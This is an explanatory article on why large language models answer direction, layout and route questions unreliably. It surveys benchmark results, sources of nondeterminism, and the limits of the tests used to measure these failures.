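# Why large language models answer spatial questions unreliably, and how tool calls are used to compensate

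## What counts as a spatial question, and when is an answer reliable?

A spatial question is one whose answer depends on where things are, which way they lie or how they are arranged. "Which pharmacy is closest to the station?" is about location. "If I walk south along the east shore of a lake, which way is the water?" is about direction, and the answer is west. "The bakery is left of the bank and the bank is left of the school; which building is in the middle?" is about layout. People ask large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions like these, and developers build the same models into navigation aids and robots. The models are often right, but they also fail on questions that differ only trivially from ones they answer correctly. Developers have tried to fix this by improving prompts, training the models further, and moving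 the calculation into ordinary software that returns the result.

### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the network picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. For the lake question, the network might give "west" a probability of 0.7 and "east" 0.3, and the reply is whichever word the program picks.

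Those probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the network better at predicting a very large body of text. That text includes a lot about lakes, shores and compass points, so the most likely word is often correct. But the model generates each word without checking a map or measuring distances on one, unless a developer has attached software that does so.

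A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A tool call is a structured request that a model writes and other software carries out, for instance by running a distance function on two pairs of coordinates and returning the result.

### Whose left?

Directions need a frame of reference. An egocentric frame is centred on the viewer, with things to the left, to the right, ahead or behind. An allocentric frame is fixed to the world, as with north and east. Converting between the two requires the viewer's heading and one addition. If someone faces south (180 degrees clockwise from north) and a church is on their right (another 90 degrees), the church is to the west (270 degrees). If they turn around, the church is on their left but still to the west.

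English speakers switch between the frames without noticing, but not every language offers the choice. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) gives the example of Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Australia that has no words for left or right and whose speakers mainly use compass directions. The technical terms also vary in meaning. In research on images, "allocentric" often means from another person's viewpoint. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) illustrates this with a waiter in a bar, who gets an egocentric request from a guest ("the red wine on your right") and an allocentric one from the bartender ("the beer on my right").

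Models have trouble converting between fixed directions and their own left and right. In the text-only grid tasks of *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), they did better with compass directions than with their own left and right. One model, facing down the y-axis, correctly wrote that the negative x direction was to its right, but then concluded that smaller x values were to its left, which would be true only if it were facing the other way. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang et al., 2026) divides spatial tasks into relating objects to one another, changing viewpoint, and keeping track of a moving position. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, correctly answered 49% of the English questions on relations and 62% of those on tracking, but only 28% of those on viewpoint. The study tested only small models and allowed no written reasoning, so the figures don't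 show what the best systems can do.

### Kinds of relation and kinds of fact

"North of", "inside" and "touching" are qualitative relations, which sort arrangements into types. "4 km away" and "on a bearing of 30 degrees" are metric, because they include a measurement. Logicians have built formal systems, called calculi, from sets of qualitative relations, choosing each set so that exactly one relation in it holds between any two things. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tests models on nine such systems, some of them about time. The Cardinal Direction Calculus has nine relations between points (the eight compass directions and "same place"). RCC-8 has eight relations between regions, including fully apart, touching, overlapping and one inside the other.

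The formal meanings can differ from everyday ones. In the Cardinal Direction Calculus, "north" means exactly due north, so a town on a bearing of one degree counts as north-east, though someone giving directions would call it north.

Metric facts determine qualitative ones, but not the reverse. A village 4 km away on a bearing of 30 degrees is about 3.5 km north and 2 km east, so it lies to the north-east. Knowing only that it lies to the north-east does not give its distance. Qualitative facts can also be too weak to determine another qualitative relation. If A is north-east of B, and B is south-west of C, then A could stand in any of the nine relations to C, and the correct answer is the whole list. Coordinates would show which one holds.

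Some spatial questions give all the necessary facts in the prompt, like the one about the bakery, the bank and the school. Others depend on facts about the world, such as which way someone faces when watching the sun set, or whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of San Diego. Reno is west, which surprises many people. In their 2024 study, Cohn and Blackwell used 100 simple questions and judged that 16 needed only world knowledge and 84 needed some reasoning. All the models got the 16 right, and 87% of the answers to the other 84 were correct.

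The boundary is blurry. The lake question looks self-contained, but answering it requires knowing that a lake lies inside its shore. The sea lies outside an island's shore, so someone on the east shore of an island has the water to the east. The distinction still helps trace errors, because a wrong answer about Reno may come from a missing or false fact, while a wrong answer about the bakery can only come from what the model did with the text in front of it.

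### Average accuracy and reliability

Average accuracy is the share of questions that a system gets right. Reliability is a stricter standard that requires the right answer on every run and for every equivalent wording. Two systems can both score 90% and differ in reliability. One always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong. The other has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, so if asked the same question five times, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Users can learn which questions to keep away from the first system, but the second system's errors have no pattern to learn.

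Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, have measured this difference. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, as well as the mean pass rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages over tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. The predictable 90% system above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. Consistency is necessary for reliability but does not guarantee it, because consistent failure also scores 1.

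Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks, not geography. They ran each model five times on each task and also on five paraphrases of each instruction. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Every model had low consistency in its outcomes, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on that measure. Models varied widely in their sensitivity to harmless rewording.

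The same gap is easy to check in spatial questions, because a tester can change a word that doesn't affect the answer. A lake is in the same place whether a person walks or cycles along its shore. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested models on 5,760 generated questions that used ten verbs of motion and six grammatical subjects. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 92%, but accuracy still varied with the verb. The model did best on "hiking", while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on "walking" and "hiking" and worst on "unicycling", "racing" and "driving". Each verb appears in an otherwise identical set of questions, so a difference in accuracy between two verbs means that some answers changed when only the verb did. Part of that difference may be chance, at least for o1, which Cohn and Blackwell could afford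 to run only once, at a cost of about $458.

Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) later gave a very small Google model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, extra training on sentences of this kind (*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*). One version scored 99.91% on the same 5,760 questions, with five mistakes. All five questions had someone unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road that runs from south-east to north-west. The road is to the north-east, but the model answered north-west. It answered correctly when the same sentence said "cycling" or "walking".

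The fault is also hard to predict from the verb alone. When Andreakis and colleagues trained a different version on questions that never contained "unicycling" or "perambulating", it answered every question with those verbs correctly. They conclude that the model matches familiar sentence patterns instead of working out where things are, and that an unusual verb in an unusual sentence was enough to break the match. That is plausible, but they ran each training set-up only once, and another run might have failed on a different word or none.

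### Why the same question can get different answers

Answers vary even when the wording is fixed, partly by design. The program normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls "a weighted random choice process". If "west" has a probability of 0.7 and "east" 0.3, about three in ten people who ask will be told that the lake is to the east.

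A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the probability of "west" rises from 0.7 to 0.84. At zero, the program takes the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

Setting the temperature to zero often does not make a hosted model, one that runs on a company's servers, give the same answer every time. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at zero. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, put direction questions to six models up to 30 times and found no combination of settings that made all six repeat their answers exactly. The only model that did so was the one they ran on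 their own computer. Average scores were steady, however, and with the temperature at zero, three repeats were usually enough to estimate the mean to within about one percentage point.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the probabilities behind one person's answer. When the lab sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times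 at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

A change that small matters only when the leading options are close in probability. *M-GATE* (2026) found that variation persists at temperature zero on the few items where two options are almost equally likely. When the program samples at random, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any near 0 or 1, so a model that gives "west" a probability of 0.99 will almost always answer "west".

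The newest spatial test with repeated runs is consistent with this. Cohn and Blackwell ran the 1,806 questions of their 2026 benchmark three times on GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2025. Its total score hardly varied, with 1,659, 1,666 and 1,663 correct answers. It got all 99 questions on the Cardinal Direction Calculus right every time. But on the hardest set, 528 questions about 22 possible relations between regions, some of which have hollows, it averaged 78% and got only 67% of the questions right on all three runs.

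Users often can't set the temperature of a reasoning model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for these models, while DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it. In a check from the paper, two identical requests to DeepSeek's R1 produced the same correct answer through differently worded derivations. An early difference between runs also has more room to grow in a long chain of thought.

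A model can be made to repeat its output exactly, but it then runs more slowly. Using software that keeps the order of the sums fixed whatever the batch size, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts out of 1,000. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. The same input then always gives the same output, even when that output is a wrong direction. A prompt that says "unicycling" instead of "cycling" is still a different input, with its own probabilities.

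## How often do models get directions and spatial relations wrong?

Someone walking along the east shore of a lake has the water to the west, while someone walking along the east shore of an island has it to the east, whichever way they are heading. If the person by the lake turns from south to north, the water moves from their right side to their left but stays to the west.

Cohn and Blackwell built a benchmark from examples like these in 2024 and tested more models on it in 2025. The models tested on it and on their 2026 benchmark, QSTRBench, were released between mid-2023 and December 2025.

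### Lakes, parks, roads and islands

For the first benchmark, Cohn and Blackwell wrote six question templates, each about someone walking. Two are about a lake and two are about an island, and in one of each pair the walker turns round. In the park template, the person walks along one side of a park, and the model must give the direction of the bandstand at its centre. In the road template, the person walks along one side of a road, and the model must say where the road is.

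They then filled in each template with every combination of ten verbs, six subjects (from "I am" to "They are"), eight headings and two sides. Each heading has only two possible sides, since someone walking south along a shore must be on its east or west side. That makes 960 versions of each template and 5,760 questions in all. They asked each question in a new chat, after instructing the model to reply with one of the eight compass directions and nothing else.

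A model that picked one of the eight directions at random would score 12.5%, but simple shortcuts that need no real spatial reasoning would score far higher. The walker always moves parallel to the shore or road, so a model that used only this fact and guessed between the two directions at right angles to the path would score 50%. A model that always named the opposite of the side in the question would score 67%, because it would get every lake, park and road question right and every island question wrong.

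None of the eight models in the 2024 test reached that level. The best, the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 59.5%, and the worst, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 25%. All eight models got the same 294 questions right, about 5% of the total, and all eight got another 628 wrong. Some of the errors were lopsided. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "north" 138 times when the answer was south but made the reverse mistake only ten times. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west and never the reverse. Other models had the opposite bias, and Cohn and Blackwell had no good explanation.

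A year later Cohn and Blackwell had results for 28 models. The table shows some of them, with the simple rules for comparison.

| Model or rule | Share of the 5,760 questions correct |
|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning model) | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 74% |
| Always naming the opposite of the side in the question | 67% |
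| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 60% |
| Mistral Small, run on a laptop | 41% |
| OLMo 2, run on a laptop | 16% |
| Random choice among eight directions | 12.5% |

Very small models can do worse than chance. Gemma 3 scored 4.4% before Andreakis and colleagues gave it extra training, and about 72% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question. In the lake, park and road questions, the answer is never a direction mentioned in the question, so a model that copies one always fails.

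### The road questions

o1 got only 55% of the road questions right, and that was the best result of any model. Since its overall score was 92%, it must have answered about 99% of the other questions correctly. Roughly 430 of its 460 or so errors were about roads.

GPT-4.5 answered all 4,800 questions about lakes, parks and islands correctly and all 960 about roads incorrectly. Cohn and Blackwell called the result suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark, a problem known as contamination. The suspicion is reasonable, because no other non-reasoning model came close to a perfect score on the five lake, park and island templates. But contamination explains the right answers better than the wrong ones, since a model that had memorised the whole answer key would have got the road questions right too.

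The wrong answers suggest a different cause for the road failures. GPT-4.5 gave a direction along the road in 91% of them and repeated the description of the road, such as "north-south", in the rest. These answers would all make sense if the question were which way the road runs. The question was "In which direction is the road?", and Cohn and Blackwell accept that adding "from" the walker would have made it clearer. They reasonably doubt that the wording explains the whole effect, since the question has already stated which way the road runs and a human reader would probably see that it must be asking something else. Still, other models showed the same pattern. In 2024, about 90% of the replies that broke the format were answers to road questions, and they included phrases such as "east to west".

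How to interpret the 92% depends on what the road template tests. If it tests reading more than direction, o1 was close to perfect on directions. If it tests both, changing the scene from a lake to a road was enough to lower the best early-2025 model's score from 99% to 55%.

### North-east is harder than north

Most models were better at the four cardinal directions than at the four intercardinal ones, such as north-east. o1 wrote more reasoning tokens on questions involving intercardinal directions, and the number varied more. GPT-3.5 Turbo was competitive with much newer models on the cardinal directions but fell behind on the intercardinal ones, so Cohn and Blackwell think written reasoning helps most with those.

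They offer two explanations for models' lower accuracy on intercardinal directions. "North-east" consists of two direction words, which could confuse a system that works with words. A question about north-east may also amount to two questions, one about north and one about east. These explanations are hard to separate in English, but testing models in languages such as Finnish and Estonian might help, because their names for the intercardinal directions don't combine the cardinal ones. Two models were exceptions. GPT-4.5 did about equally well on both kinds of direction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.5% of the south-east questions right but only 61.4% of those with the answer north.

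The most common mistake also differed between models. For five, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was the exact opposite of the right answer, which is what a model would give if it confused lakes with islands. For 11 others, it was an answer 90 degrees off, which neither that confusion nor mishandling the walker's turn would produce.

For o1, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on its high setting, the median wrong answer used noticeably more reasoning tokens than the median right one. A likely reason is that hard questions lead to both more reasoning and more errors.

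### Converses, neighbours and compositions

Six of the formal systems in QSTRBench are about space and three are about time. Cohn and Blackwell asked three types of question about each system, and RCC-8 is a good example for explaining those types.

The converse of a spatial relation is the same fact stated with the two regions in the opposite order. If a pond lies inside a park without touching the park's edge, the converse is that the park contains the pond, with some park all the way round it. Every relation in RCC-8 has exactly one converse.

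The conceptual neighbours of a relation are the relations that could come next if the regions moved or changed shape smoothly. If a pond lies inside a park without touching its edge, it may spread until it touches part of the edge, so "inside and touching the edge" is a neighbour. It may also reach the whole edge at once and fill the park, so "equal" is a neighbour too. "Partly overlapping" is not, because the pond has to reach the edge before it can cross it.

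Composition combines two facts to work out a third. If a pond is inside a park, clear of its edge, and the park touches the grounds of a school, then the pond and the school grounds must be fully apart. Often, more than one relation is possible. If the park instead partly overlaps a flood zone, there are five possible relations between the zone and the pond. The zone might miss the pond, touch it, cover part of it, or cover all of it with or without touching its edge. The zone cannot lie inside the pond or match it exactly, because part of the zone is outside the park. A composition table lists the possible results for every pair of relations, and RCC-8 has 64 pairs.

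Early models did badly at spatial relations. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023), Cohn told ChatGPT-4 that x is apart from y and y is apart from z. All eight RCC-8 relations between x and z are then possible, but ChatGPT-4 answered that x and z must be apart or touching. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024), Cohn and Blackwell tested six models on 49 compositions of this kind, 30 times each. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a completely correct list of possible relations 34.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one reply, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated that all eight relations were possible but wrote two of them backwards.

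### QSTRBench results

In QSTRBench, an answer is correct only if the whole list of relations is right. RCC-8 allows 255 different non-empty lists, so a random answer to a composition question has a 0.4% chance of being correct.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 6%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 89% at its default reasoning effort and 92% at high effort, which lets the model write more intermediate steps. Running the benchmark cost $49.82 at default effort and $77.28 at high effort, or 55% more.

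Whether a model reasons made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.1, released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, adjusts how much it reasons for each question. It wrote an average of 24 tokens per question and scored 22%, while GPT-5 wrote 4,149 and scored 90%. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have lost most of the accuracy on questions like these.

The 92% also combines a higher score on time with a lower one on space. Almost half of the 1,806 questions are about time, such as whether one interval starts before another. Based on Cohn and Blackwell's published counts, GPT-5.2 on high correctly answered about 98% of the questions on time and 86% of those on space. Most of the spatial errors were on questions about one system, RCC-22. Without it, the spatial score would be about 97%.

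Compass directions were among the easier subjects. A typical composition in the Cardinal Direction Calculus is that if x is due north of y and y is due east of z, then x is north-east of z. Grok-4 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-5.2's perfect score. Four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o, failed on the simplest case, which is that if x is north of y and y is north of z, then x is north of z. Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025) had found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?* that the reasoning models they tested still made mistakes on these compositions.

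STAR is a similar system that numbers directions from 0 to 7 instead of using compass names. Only GPT-5.2 on its high setting answered all 99 STAR questions correctly. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every question right with compass names but not with numbers, although the geometry is much the same. Cohn and Blackwell take this and similar results as a sign that models do not transfer their abilities from one notation to another.

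Across all the models, converses were the easiest type of question and conceptual neighbours the hardest. Some mistakes recurred across runs. For example, two overlapping regions can shift until they match exactly, so "equal" is a neighbour of "partly overlapping", but GPT-5.2 on high left it out in all three runs. On compositions, most models left out possible relations, as ChatGPT-4 had done in 2023, but five of the six best models more often added impossible ones.

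### Why RCC-22 is so hard

RCC-22 takes account of hollows. A boat in the middle of a horseshoe-shaped harbour is inside the hollow of the harbour wall but does not touch the wall, so in RCC-8 the two are "apart". RCC-22 divides "apart" and "touching" into 16 finer relations, depending on whether each region is outside, partly inside or wholly inside the hollow of the other.

Grok-4 scored highest, with 415 out of 528, or 79%. GPT-5.2's 78% is effectively level with that, especially since Grok-4 had only one run. Some of GPT-5.2's errors were systematic. In every run, it failed on a whole block of compositions that combine a relation in which both regions are outside each other's hollows with one in which only one region is outside the other's hollow.

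The number of relations can't be the whole reason, because one of the systems about time has 25 and GPT-5.2 got 98% of its questions right. Cohn and Blackwell think scarce training data plays a part. Few texts describe RCC-22 in detail, and they were the first to publish its list of neighbours. But they also found that o1 did best on RCC-22 when they replaced the relation names with made-up words, which shouldn't help a model that only lacks material to recall. The names may be part of the problem. One RCC-22 name is split into nine tokens, while RCC-8 names average fewer than two, and GPT-5.2 on high sometimes answered with RCC-8 names by mistake. The experiments don't settle which of these factors matters most.

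### Newer models and left-right errors

Scores for the newest models on these benchmarks are harder to find. Andreakis and colleagues reported in November 2026 that their fine-tuned small model answers all 5,760 direction questions correctly, but they compared it with the scores from 2024 and 2025 and did not test any recent frontier models. Most of the models in QSTRBench are from 2025.

In a different test, Snap, which makes Snapchat and augmented-reality glasses, gave 16 models 80 questions on the geometry that such glasses need. The models included several from 2026, though not the latest. In Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 came first with 93.8%, and nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on questions about how objects relate to one another.

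The same models had much more trouble with left and right. All 16 failed a question about the direction of a sidestep to the left, and all 16 failed one about the angle to turn towards a target, where a positive angle meant that the target was on the left. Common errors were giving the right-hand direction instead of the left-hand one and flipping the sign of the angle. Some of these failures may not be spatial, because Snap required answers in a particular programming style and marked models down for leaving out a required operation or the final answer line. But *SpatialText* (2026), which uses only text, found a similar pattern, with models strong on north and south but weak on left and right and on clock-face directions.

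Snap also found that more reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 lost two points with its reasoning turned up, whereas on QSTRBench it gained three. Snap explains that its questions are short and depend on conventions, such as which way counts as positive, so a model that starts with the wrong convention will reason to a wrong answer. On a composition question with a long list of possibilities, the model can use extra steps to check each one. That would explain the different results, although the differences are small, and two points on an 80-question test is only one or two questions.

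### Limits of the benchmarks

Few people would ask the questions in these benchmarks. The QSTRBench questions are about regions called x and y, the prompt defines every relation, and each way of presenting a question has only one phrasing. The direction questions are closer to everyday English, but all 5,760 come from six sentence templates. A model can lose a sixth of the marks because it has trouble with one template, as GPT-4.5 did, or get full marks by learning six patterns. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would be wrong when a person asks for directions, and that error rate might be higher or lower.

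The answer key can be debatable too. One of the 100 questions in Cohn and Blackwell's smaller set describes a stadium with a north-facing entrance and a VIP section on the left. All eight models answered west, but the keyed answer is east. East is correct for someone walking in, who faces south, while west is correct for someone looking out through the entrance.

The direction prompt may have lowered some models' accuracy by ending with "No yapping", which was meant to keep replies short. Cohn and Blackwell now advise against this instruction, because models that don't reason before answering may need to write out their steps in the reply. The instruction could explain part of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1, since o1 could reason at length before giving its one-word answer.

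Contamination is difficult to rule out for any public benchmark. Cohn and Blackwell put their questions online, and one of them had used several of the templates in talks before the 2024 test. On QSTRBench, models may also recall composition tables from the research literature instead of working out the answers. To check, QSTRBench ran its RCC-8 questions on o1 with the relations described in different ways. o1 scored 81% when the definitions were removed and it had to rely on its training. It scored 80% when the names were swapped, so that "disconnected" stood for overlapping and so on, which means that it could follow the prompt against its training. It fell to 53% when the questions used made-up names and small text diagrams in place of definitions. These results suggest that o1 used both recall and reasoning, and that it had trouble when it had neither familiar names nor definitions in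 words.

The models had no tools in either benchmark, so the results are a fair measure of the models but not of the products people build with them. On one STAR question, Moonshot's Kimi K2 tried trigonometry, wrote a long chain of sines and cosines, and stopped without a valid answer. Cohn and Blackwell point out that existing symbolic solvers would score 100% on QSTRBench if something could translate every question into the solvers' notation without error.

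The questions are also short. A direction question describes one person and one place, and a composition question combines two facts. A set of walking directions may have ten or more steps, each depending on the ones before it.

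## How well do models follow routes and read layouts?

Suppose a robot stands on a grid at (2, 1), two squares east and one square north of the origin, facing north. It is told to go forward three squares, turn right, go forward two, turn right, go forward one, and then step two squares to its left without turning.

| Instruction | Position afterwards | Heading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | north |
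| Forward 3 | (2, 4) | north |
| Turn right | (2, 4) | east |
| Forward 2 | (4, 4) | east |
| Turn right | (4, 4) | south |
| Forward 1 | (4, 3) | south |
| Step left 2 | (6, 3) | south |

The prompt contains every fact needed for the answer, but the model must track the robot's two coordinates and its heading, at least one of which changes with every instruction. A model that loses track of any of them will usually be wrong from then on. The heading is easy to lose. A model that kept taking "left" to mean west, as it did at the start, would finish at (2, 3), four squares from the right place. Working out where the starting square is from the robot's point of view requires one more conversion. The square is four to the west and two to the south, and since the robot faces south, that is ahead and to the right.

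### Following instructions

Small error rates add up over a long route. If a model carries out each instruction correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets a six-step route right 94% of the time, a 50-step route 61% of the time and a 200-step route 13% of the time.

The simplest tests don't require the model to track which way it is facing. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models a starting coordinate and a list of moves up, down, left or right, and asked for the final coordinate. Across 90 such routes, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini declined as the lists got longer, while o1 made no mistakes on routes of up to 29 steps.

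Route tasks are much harder when "left" and "forward" depend on which way the traveller is facing. In one task from *Grid Spatial Understanding*, the model reads a list of squares and writes instructions for that path, and every step has to be right. Each test set has 100 questions. Qwen2.5-72B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, got all of them right when "left" and "forward" always meant the same directions on the grid, but only 47% when the directions turned with the traveller. GPT-4o fell from 89% to 67%. On one long route, GPT-4o was facing west, turned right and concluded that it was facing east instead of north, although it handled the same turn correctly on shorter routes. Larger models often worked out the new heading after a turn and then ignored it in the next step, the mistake that would put the robot at (2, 3). Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes on any of these navigation tasks.

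In *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, presented at the spatial information conference COSIT, Ithivatana and Bennett (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, in a simulated warehouse laid out as a grid. An agent follows a mixture of egocentric and allocentric instructions, and the model must report the agent's final compass direction relative to a target object. A simulator supplies the correct answers. Each experiment had 100 instances. The model was highly accurate on short and moderately long sets of instructions and less accurate on long ones.

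The same pattern appears in a test with much longer sequences, Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*. It has a square board with several particles on it, and both the board and the particles can move and turn. When the board moves or turns, its particles go with it, and a particle that crosses one edge reappears at the opposite edge. For example, a particle facing south that takes one step backward still faces south. If the board then turns by 180 degrees, the particle faces north. The 330 questions have between 10 and 200 actions each. GPT-5-mini scored 45%, GPT-5 scored 74% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 99%.

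GPT-5.4 therefore made about three mistakes. If the five sequence lengths are equally common, the questions contain about 25,000 actions, so it made roughly one mistake per 8,000 actions. Most people would do far worse without taking notes, and the result is strong evidence that the best models can now keep track of position and heading over long routes.

The other models on the leaderboard scored much lower. Of the 33 models, 19 scored between 11% and 16%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered every compass question in Cohn and Blackwell's QSTRBench correctly. Those questions combine at most two directions, while the shortest sequence in the leaderboard's test has ten actions. Some of the low scores may also come from formatting, because a question counts as wrong if the model fails to produce a valid answer in ten attempts.

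### Planning a route

Ithivatana and Bennett also asked models to find the shortest route through the warehouse. In some problems, the agent had to carry an object or push pallets to their places in a set order. Accuracy fell much more sharply on these planning tasks than on long instructions. The researchers gave a smaller set of planning problems to three stronger models, ChatGPT-5.2 with extended thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok Expert, and even these had difficulty pushing pallets in order.

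Planning is harder because the model must choose each step as well as carry it out. In a ten-by-ten warehouse, an agent can be on any of 100 squares with any of four headings, which makes 400 states. Adding two pallets raises the number to nearly 3.9 million (100 × 99 × 98 × 4). An ordinary search program checks the reachable states in order of distance until it finds the goal, but a language model has to do something similar in writing or guess well. Pushing also creates dead ends. An agent that can push but not pull can't move a pallet out of a corner, so an early mistake may rule out every solution.

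Ithivatana and Bennett found that models were more robust when problems used coloured walls as landmarks instead of compass directions. "Towards the red wall" and "north" can mean the same thing in a rectangular room, so the geometry doesn't explain the benefit. Compass directions may be harder because the model must first work out how north relates to the grid's rows and columns, and row numbers can increase northward or southward. The model has less to work out when the prompt names a wall and says where it is. This fits Cohn and Blackwell's finding that models answered compass questions correctly but failed on similar questions that used numbers for directions.

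### Reading a layout from text

A layout question gives the positions of several things and asks how they relate. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted tests that psychologists use on people and animals. In one, the test-taker has to imagine standing next to a bat, facing a book, and say where a third object is. They gave most of the tests both as pictures and as text, with rows of characters in place of the picture. The strongest models of the time performed near chance on changing viewpoint, rotating shapes and completing mazes. They did much better on some tests of attention and short-term memory, especially in text.

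*Grid Spatial Understanding* repeats the viewpoint question with coordinates. The score is the number of correct direction words in the reply divided by the number of different direction words in the reply and answer key combined, so replying "front" when the answer is "front, left" scores 50 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 96 at locating a target relative to the viewer, but 65.5 at locating it relative to another object from the viewer's perspective. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 and 93 on the same tasks. On the second task, many models swapped front and back, writing that a target between the viewer and the other object was behind that object.

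The dataset also asks models to name the shape formed by a list of blocks, such as a column or a cube. GPT-4o scored 53 on the shape words and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87. In questions that combined all three skills, Gemini had to follow a route, pick out two block structures from a mixed list and say where one was relative to the other. Its score for direction words fell to 62. It sometimes confused similar shapes and still had some trouble with front and back.

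### Furnished rooms

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on furnished rooms. Each room is a JSON file, a text format with labelled fields, that gives the corners of every object in metres. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms, and the other 200 rooms came from 3D home scenes designed by people. Each room has eight questions, for a total of 16,000. A geometry program computes the correct answers, and a model's number counts as right if it is within 2% of the correct value, or within 5% for floor area.

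The most accurate model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, answered 75% of the questions correctly overall, but its accuracy depended heavily on the question and the room.

| Question | Kitchens | Living rooms | Rooms designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the centres of two objects | 99.3% | 99.3% | 78.5% |
| Angle from one object to another | 98.5% | 97.3% | 74.0% |
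| Which objects block a line of sight | 94.2% | 94.0% | 70.0% |
| Whether a new object fits | 92.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| How far an object can slide | 85.5% | 89.8% | 60.5% |
| Free floor area | 99.0% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| A path that avoids every obstacle | 64.2% | 66.0% | 33.5% |
| Largest rectangle that fits in the free space | 62.8% | 28.2% | 9.5% |

Accuracy on distances drops in the rooms designed by people largely because of the objects' shapes. In the generated rooms, every object is a rectangle lined up with the walls, so its centre is the average of its corners. The rooms designed by people have about 150 corner points each, compared with 41 to 47 in the generated ones, and contain irregular outlines, for which averaging the corners doesn't work. For example, an L-shaped sofa with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), in metres, has a corner average of (1, 1),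 but its true centre is about (0.83, 0.83), 24 cm away. If two objects are 3 m apart, an error of that size along the line between them is about 8% of the distance, four times the tolerance. The shoelace formula gives the correct centre by adding up products of neighbouring corners' coordinates around the outline, but models often made errors applying it.

When calculating floor area, models also often counted overlapping objects twice, for example by adding the area of a television to that of the stand beneath it. Such overlaps are rare in the generated kitchens and common in the living rooms. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right floor area for 97.8% of the kitchens and 0.2% of the living rooms. It could evidently do the arithmetic, but its method works only when nothing overlaps.

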